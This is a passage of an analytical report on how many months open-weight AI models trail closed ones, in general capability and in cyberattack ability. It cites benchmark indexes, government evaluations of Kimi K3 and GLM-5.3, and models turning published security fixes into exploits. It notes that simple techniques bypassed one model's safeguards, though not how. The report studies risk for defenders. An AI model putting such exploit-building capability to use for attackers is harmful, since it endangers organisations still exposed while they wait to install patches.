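The change from three months to four is also hard to interpret, because averaging over score levels gives more weight to periods of fast progress than averaging over days does. Suppose the frontier rises 6 points in one year, and open-weight models take twelve months to match each point. The next year it rises 14 points, and they take three months to match each one. The average lag is 7.5 months over the two years but 5.7 months over the 20 points.

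Epoch's scores had also changed in the meantime, because Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds new results. In October 2025, Epoch described the 7-point score gap as similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. By May 2026, those two models were less than 3 points apart on the index, so a 7-point gap in one version is hard to compare with an 8-point gap in another. Epoch called the May lag of four months "slightly larger" than October's, but it is well within October's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

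### GPT-4's year in the lead

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days, according to an analysis that Epoch AI published in July 2026. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. It may seem odd that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months over a period that includes those 352 days, when no model could beat GPT-4.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4's lead ended when any other model caught up, while the lag lasted until an open-weight model did. The lead ended in February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, another closed model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, as the first open-weight model to catch up with GPT-4, after about 14 months, though it only tied, at 125 against 126.

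The October average includes this long wait, but only for the few points on the scale just below GPT-4's score. Above that score, open-weight models matched closed ones much sooner. They caught up with the frontier in July 2024 and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Because Epoch averaged over score levels, these short lags outweighed the long one and kept the average low.

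The length of later leads doesn't measure the lag either. After GPT-4, the median model to top the index stayed there for about seven weeks before being overtaken, usually by another closed model. Closed developers can pass one another every two months while all of them remain half a year ahead of the best open-weight model. The analysis also counted a model as the new leader if it scored even slightly higher, whereas the lag estimates treat small differences as ties.

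### Models that are missing or flattered

Epoch thinks its May estimate could understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones.

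Epoch also can't score a model that nobody outside its developer has tested, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. This doesn't affect the lag between released models, but it matters to anyone counting on early warning, since a company may find a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model months before Epoch can start measuring the lag.

Leaving out open-weight models causes the opposite error. In October 2025, Epoch warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because several recent open-weight models had too few test results to get a score. It expected OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to improve on DeepSeek's R1, the best open-weight model in its data, but gpt-oss-120b later scored slightly below R1. However, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which also had no score in October, later scored more than 3 points above R1, so the gap had looked too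 large, as Epoch warned.

Epoch AI also used the index to compare countries and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. This differs from the open-weight lag because it includes closed Chinese models and excludes open American ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which shortened the open-weight lag in 2024.

### After May 2026

As of the end of October 2026, Epoch's list of its work on open-weight models included no newer estimate of the general lag, but its July data allow a rough update. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, scored 152.7 in the July version of the index. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4, had passed that level seven months earlier. The best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 8.6 points ahead of GLM-5.2. These figures are close to those from Epoch's stricter method in May, but they describe one model on one day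 rather than an average.

Moonshot later released the much larger Kimi K3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary, unofficial ECI fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He also thought the model would do worse in practical use than its benchmark results suggested.

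## Is the gap really shrinking?

Whether the gap is shrinking depends on the tests. On the most widely quoted index of AI models, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones fell from nearly ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months in the first half of 2026. On private benchmarks, the lag was eight to ten months in 2026 and had been growing since January 2025. Epoch AI's average of four months falls between the two. Open-weight models seem to have gained ground in coding and in agentic tasks, which a model does step by step with software tools. The evidence for a general gain is much weaker.

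### How to time a catch-up

The figure of eight to ten months comes from a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the analysis sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also finds a 130-day lag for R1, using a different index.

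The 4.3-month lag can be assigned to either release date. A backward-looking lag is assigned to the open-weight release, here January 2025, and measures how long closed models had already had the ability. A forward-looking lag is assigned to the closed release, here September 2024, and measures how long open-weight models then took to match it. Someone planning defences against a new closed model needs the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it until an open-weight model catches up. Averaging only the recent lags that have ended would give too low a figure, because it leaves out closed models that haven't been matched yet. The LessWrong analysis therefore uses the backward-looking lag, as do most published estimates.

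Even for o1, the answer depends on the tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several reasoning benchmarks and found R1 still 12 points behind o1. On that measure, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, after eight and a half months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models had still not caught up after 11 months on WeirdML, a machine-learning test.

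The LessWrong method also tends to give longer lags than methods that use only a model's final score. One release can pass several score thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models passed long before. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 contributed a lag of about ten months on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

### Private and public tests

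The LessWrong analysis covers about 110 cases of open models catching up with closed ones, across eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. On the public benchmarks, the lag was only four to six months. On both sets, it was shortest around the release of R1 and then grew. Seeing the same pattern on two separate sets of tests makes the growth more believable, but some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves. Deciding which comparisons were fair also took judgement. The researchers left most of those decisions to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled it where they thought it had rejected too many comparisons.

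The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found a similar lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI's method resembles Epoch's, but it uses individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope. CAISI reports capability on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a chance of more than 90%.

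The results on single tests were very uneven:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles; semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
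| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 on well-known science and maths tests but fell well behind on tests that DeepSeek's own report didn't feature. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look worst.

There are still reasons to doubt the eight-month figure. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, but V4 Pro took only one test in abstract reasoning and one in hacking, so each of those tests carried a fifth of the total weight. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the challenges. Leaving out the slope means assuming that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI is also an American agency rating foreign competitors of American companies.

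CAISI's next evaluation shows how much the mix of tests can affect the measured gap. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, so the lag had apparently fallen from eight months to six since the spring. Outside hacking, however, GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as V4 Pro, with 75 per cent against 74 on SWE-Bench Verified and 42 against 44 on PortBench. Some of the improvement probably comes from the lack of an abstract reasoning test in the July results, since V4 Pro had done badly in that area in May.

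### The index on which open models nearly caught up

Artificial Analysis combines about ten benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long after a closed model each of the 23 open-weight models that set a new open-weight record on this index reached the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind, was 2.2 months behind on this index.

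*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates that agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index. The blogger considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general capability.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lag on the Intelligence Index, and it reached zero around 3 December 2026. But when Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, the average lag was just under five months and the line through it was almost flat.

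Training data may explain why open-weight models do so well on coding. Developers now train models on large sets of practice tasks that a computer can mark. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new sets, and that followers, often Chinese, later buy them at a steep discount. He expects Chinese companies to keep up on any benchmark in the index that practice tasks can mirror, but to struggle more in accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is harder to get. If he is right, the lag could stay short on the index while growing in the fields that closed developers move into next.

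Cloutier and colleagues conclude more generally that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1. In the agentic era, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Three eras are not many to base a rule on, and newer closed models soon surpass the first one of an era. OpenAI had already released o3 by the time DeepSeek matched o1 on the paper's tests.

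### Which way the errors run

Training aimed at public benchmarks makes the lag between open-weight and closed models look shorter than it is. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can raise public scores by building practice tasks that closely mimic the test, and Semafor compares benchmarks to take-home exams. In an analysis on LessWrong, the lag was about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, which gives a rough idea of the effect. That figure may overstate it, because all three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis were private, and open-weight models may simply be worse at reasoning.

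Some closed developers have had advantages on private tests too. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI send their puzzles to closed models through the developers' own services. If these advantages helped closed models reach each score earlier than they otherwise would have, the measured lag is longer than the real one.

Poor hosting also makes the lag look longer than it is. Private testers avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use another company's copy of the model. A faulty set-up can lower the model's score without anyone noticing. Poor hosting can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce the developer's scores. But small choices still affected the scores, as when GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse at maths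 without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

Epoch found in October 2025 that testing too few open-weight models has the same effect. The LessWrong post tried to exclude comparisons with this problem. Testers also tend to run more closed models, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky score that makes the measured gap start too early.

The effort setting used in a test can favour either open or closed models. Moonshot ran all its published tests of Kimi K3 at maximum effort, and Mowshowitz writes that this typically uses many more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) than similar tests of the best closed models. K3 would probably have been further behind in a comparison at equal cost.

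These errors don't fully cancel out, but the ones that overstate the lag are so small that correcting them would not bring the private results down to two or three months. CAISI avoided the hosting problem and still found a lag of six to eight months. For general capability in mid-2026, a lag of about six months is more believable than two months.

### Kimi K3: weeks or months?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who put the new gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks". He wrote that people had thought Chinese models were six to eight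 months behind.

His claim holds on the Intelligence Index. K3 came third, below the 37-day-old Fable 5 and above the 49-day-old Claude Opus 4.8, which makes the lag five to seven weeks.

scaling01 objected that Moonshot's own tests were a poor guide to general capability. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, 24 covered images or agentic tasks. None covered hacking, biology or very long documents, and there was little serious maths. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5 on only 12. When Epoch tested K3 on FrontierMath, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. From these early results, scaling01 calculated an unofficial ECI of 155.5, a level that closed models had reached about five months earlier.

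Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought Moonshot was closer in the later stages of training, where it had trained K3 partly on the outputs of Claude models, and further behind in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind.

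| Basis for the estimate | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, nearest closed models (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index, fitted trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 months |
| Another Artificial Analysis index, from the release of the weights (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| Lambert's judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest closed models (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
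| Preliminary ECI, fitted trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months |
| Mowshowitz's judgement | At least 4, median 6 |
| Quality of pretraining (Greenblatt) | About 8 months |

Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had been six to nine months before K3, so he too thought it had shrunk. Mowshowitz agreed that it was the smallest so far. Both disagreed with Fedasiuk about how small it had become, and later evidence favours them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 significantly below the best closed models at hacking. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 could outscore Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they preferred Fable for their daily work.

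### The lag in December 2026

By December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Raschka uses this index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, which makes old and new models hard to compare. To measure the gap, he counts back from the day the public could download an open-weight model to the day the first closed model with the same score became publicly available.

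| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo was the best American open-weight model but not the best overall. Among the others, the lag has fallen since R1 but is barely shorter than it was in July 2024. The fall from nearly ten months on the Intelligence Index starts with a different model, DeepSeek V3, in December 2024. The indexes differ more on how far behind open-weight models used to be than on how far behind they are now. yaroslavvb warns that the Intelligence Index ranks the weakest early models unreliably because its tests are hard enough for today's models.

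On 3 December, the day Dborin's line reached zero, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Of those days, 29 had accumulated because no better open-weight model had come out since 4 November.

The forward-looking lag is probably longer. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points more than the open-weight K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Raschka's figures also imply that Fable 5 scored between 323 and 337 when it came out in June. The top score therefore rose by 31 to 45 points in just under six months. If open-weight models improve at that pace, they will need four to six months to reach 368.

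Measuring the gap on a single date can also mislead. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the ECI gap at five points on 1 September, down from Epoch's average of eight earlier in the year. According to Raschka, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that same day. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

### Models that companies hold back

All these figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. Its own staff had been using a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, about the same as Fable 5's, which the public got on 9 June.

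On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 when its weights came out on 4 November. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, the lag at that level depends on when the clock starts:

| Start of the clock | Time until Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview | 8.3 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 6.9 months |
| The public can use Fable 5 | 4.9 months |

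These are upper limits, since another open-weight model may have caught up before K3.1 Pro did. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview on the ECI between late December 2026 and March 2027, or 8.6 to 11 months after its announcement. K3.1 Pro took less time than that to catch up on the Progress Index, but it may not have matched Mythos Preview on the ECI.

When closed labs hold models back, the true lag is longer than the lag measured from public releases, but this doesn't show that the true lag has been growing. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If these two cases are typical, the public figures missed more of the lag in 2023 than in 2026.

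### What a month is worth

The faster closed models improve, the more ability each month of lag represents. Mowshowitz wrote about K3 that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". On Epoch's index, the frontier gained about 3 points every six months before reasoning models arrived and about 7 points afterwards.

Task length makes the difference easier to picture. The research group METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and found that open-weight models trailed by 4.4 months, while the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two follows from those figures:

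closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

When closed models can do 12-hour tasks, open-weight models can do tasks of about seven hours. The next table keeps the lag at 4.4 months and changes only the speed of progress. The four-month doubling time is scaling01's figure for software tasks. The first and last rows are hypothetical and included for comparison.

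| Doubling time | Closed ÷ open | Open-weight task length when closed models reach 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 8.2 hours |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 | 6.9 hours |
| 4 months | 2.1 | 5.6 hours |
| 2 months | 4.6 | 2.6 hours |

If the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, the lag would have to fall from 4.4 months to 3.2 to keep the ratio at 1.74. Someone who looked only at the lag would think open-weight models were catching up.

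Mozilla's own curves, however, suggest that the gap is shrinking, because they show open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months. If the open and closed rates both held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR had tested few open-weight models by mid-2026, and Dborin's line shows how badly such projections can fail.

If AI progress speeds up while open models stay the same amount of time behind closed ones, Scott Alexander's case for relying on better closed models gets stronger. A hospital replacing its equipment would get as much notice of each new danger as before, but more dangers would arrive while it was still dealing with the last one.

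## How far behind are open models in dangerous capabilities, and have defenders used the time?

The best open-weight models of 2026 were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The US government's biology tests don't show the lag in months. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a closed model that was unusually good at hacking, and they used it to find thousands of flaws in important software. But the AI-assisted attacks British officials saw that autumn mostly exploited weaknesses organisations already knew how to prevent.

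### Why the general lag can mislead

Open models' average lag across maths, coding and science may not show how soon criminals will be able to download a good hacking model, which a hospital preparing for cyberattacks needs to know. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old closed model overall, but at hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. Kimi K3, by contrast, did far worse than the leading American models at hacking, though some commentators thought it was only weeks behind in general.

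The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would get many examples of programming but few of hacking. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a closed developer's safeguards can make open models lag further in a dangerous skill without affecting their lag in general capability.

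### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

For its July 2026 analysis, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 separate tasks, with five attempts per task for each model. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight needed a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every difficulty level. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

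AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on this test, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI's range stops at seven months because it describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two.

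AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it fails to follow a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill needed. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened. How much this helped attackers depends on how fast closed models were improving. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Applying both rates to both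 lags gives the following ratios:

| Period | Lag | Closed ÷ open task length, doubling every 8 months | Closed ÷ open task length, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | 1.7 to 2.4 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

Open-weight models gained ground if progress was constant at either rate. If progress instead sped up from the slower rate to the faster one between the two periods, the ratio went from 1.7–2.4 to 1.8–2.8, and open-weight models did not gain ground. A gain is more likely, because the 4.7-month estimate covers the whole period since late 2024 and so replaces the older one.

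Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts wouldn't help with a step that V4-Pro can never do, but they could make up for some unreliability.

### Kimi K3 at hacking

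UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and it scores higher the more control the exploit gives. They also ran K3 on The Last Ones.

| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
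|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 20 of 41, on average | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress on The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The first model of any kind to do so was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 100 days before Moonshot announced K3. The lag was therefore a little over three months for completing the attack at all, and longer for completing it reliably, because the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

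The network in The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker might be content with one success in ten. In a real company, the security team might notice the failed attempts and step in before one succeeded. K3's overall hacking estimate is also less certain than those for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

The institutes tested the US models without the separate filters that normally screen requests, in order to measure the models' full ability. Most attackers would have to use the public versions, which have the filters on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work. An ordinary criminal may therefore get more help from K3 than from a closed model that scores twice as high.

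### GLM-5.3 reaches Mythos Preview's level

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic later found that simple techniques got past those safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of models similar to Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open-weight models are dangerous.

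Z.ai's own figures give some support to the comparison. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent when CAISI tested it, although the two set-ups may have differed. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag would be nearly five months.

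In the same figures, the lag varies between hacking tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent of Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. It was far behind at exploiting them, with 54 per cent against 78. Longer attacks were also difficult for it. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

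Epoch AI published a hacking version of its capabilities index on 16 October. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, and Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count those months back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been out for seven weeks. On that reading, the lag at release was 4 to 5.5 months, which fits the comparison with Mythos Preview.

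The firm Lyptus Research got a similar result from 291 tasks, finding open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. It also found that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete doubled every 5.7 months, so open models could do tasks about half as long.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag at hacking |
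|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 291 tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, Epoch's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, probably counted from October |

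These estimates agree fairly well, considering how different the tests are. But they all describe past models, and closed models have improved a great deal since the spring. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Defenders can't yet know how long they have before someone releases an open-weight model that can do the same.

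### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the danger of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81. K3 had scored 33 per cent on the same test, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

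The small effect fits Casper and colleagues' doubts about filtering out hacking skills. A model that is good at finding and fixing software faults has already learned much of what it needs to exploit them. In late October, Epoch's researchers thought K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, even after the filtering. If so, the lag in November was shorter than the October index implies.

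### Biology

Filtering training data should work better for biology than for hacking, because a developer can leave out much of virology without making its model worse at writing software. A filtered open-weight model could be years behind closed models in dangerous biology but only a few months behind in everything else. An unfiltered model might be no further behind in biology than it is overall. The lag in hacking is therefore a poor guide to the lag in biology.

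GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biological questions much more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A model that made things up could therefore have scored as highly as one that knew the subject, so the results are evidence about safeguards but not about knowledge.

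General science tests don't show how far behind open models are in dangerous biology either. GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which includes graduate-level biology, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of science olympiad problems it scored 75 per cent, against 83 for Mythos Preview. This suggests that GLM-5.2 knows a lot of ordinary biology, but exam questions don't test the practical skills needed to grow a virus in a laboratory. To state a lag in months, testers would have to give closed and open-weight models the same test of practical virology, and CAISI's assessment does not include one.

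### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic came close to deliberately testing the idea that a lag gives defenders time when it released Mythos Preview. It expected other models to catch up, so it limited access to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. By Anthropic's account, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If GLM-5.3 was the first such model, defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

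Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Makers do seem to be releasing many fixes. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

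Installing the fixes is slower. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a patch first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many patches require shutting something down. Project Glasswing could do little about these delays, because most of the people who have to install the updates had no access to the model.

Some defenders have used open-weight models. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to hack into it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital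 can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face is also an AI company, with staff who know how to run such a model during an emergency.

### When the fix reveals the flaw

A published security fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't yet received the update is still exposed. The time between publication and delivery is called the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had built working exploits for eight of 18 recent fixes in Firefox and eight of 21 in Windows. The slowest Windows exploit took 5.7 hours.

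By October an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on every version of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, giving it only the information that was public when each version came out. The model built a working exploit for all six versions, using about $1,000 of computing for each. A user could have lost files and stored passwords just by visiting a web page. Epoch allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12.

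The $1,000 leaves out most of what Epoch spent on Firefox, which was more than $100,000 including early tests and building a realistic environment to run them in. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once. Epoch spent about $100,000 more trying to attack Chrome and failed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an exploit is only one step, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

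Even with those reservations, the result weakens the argument that defenders have time. Once attackers can download a model that turns a published fix into an exploit within two days, an organisation that takes the median 43 days to patch a flaw is exposed for about 41 of them, and this happens again with each new fix. The lag of several months is longer than 43 days, but it protects organisations only until attackers can download such a model. Browsers are exposed for less time because they update themselves. Every flaw that Project Glasswing finds also needs a fix, which attackers can then study.

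Software makers can shorten the gap. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that may still be too slow. Epoch told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about a previously unknown flaw that the latest attacks had used, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

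On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes criminals using AI models to run automated tools that security testers had built for legitimate work. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to the wide availability of these tools and of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of the tools was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

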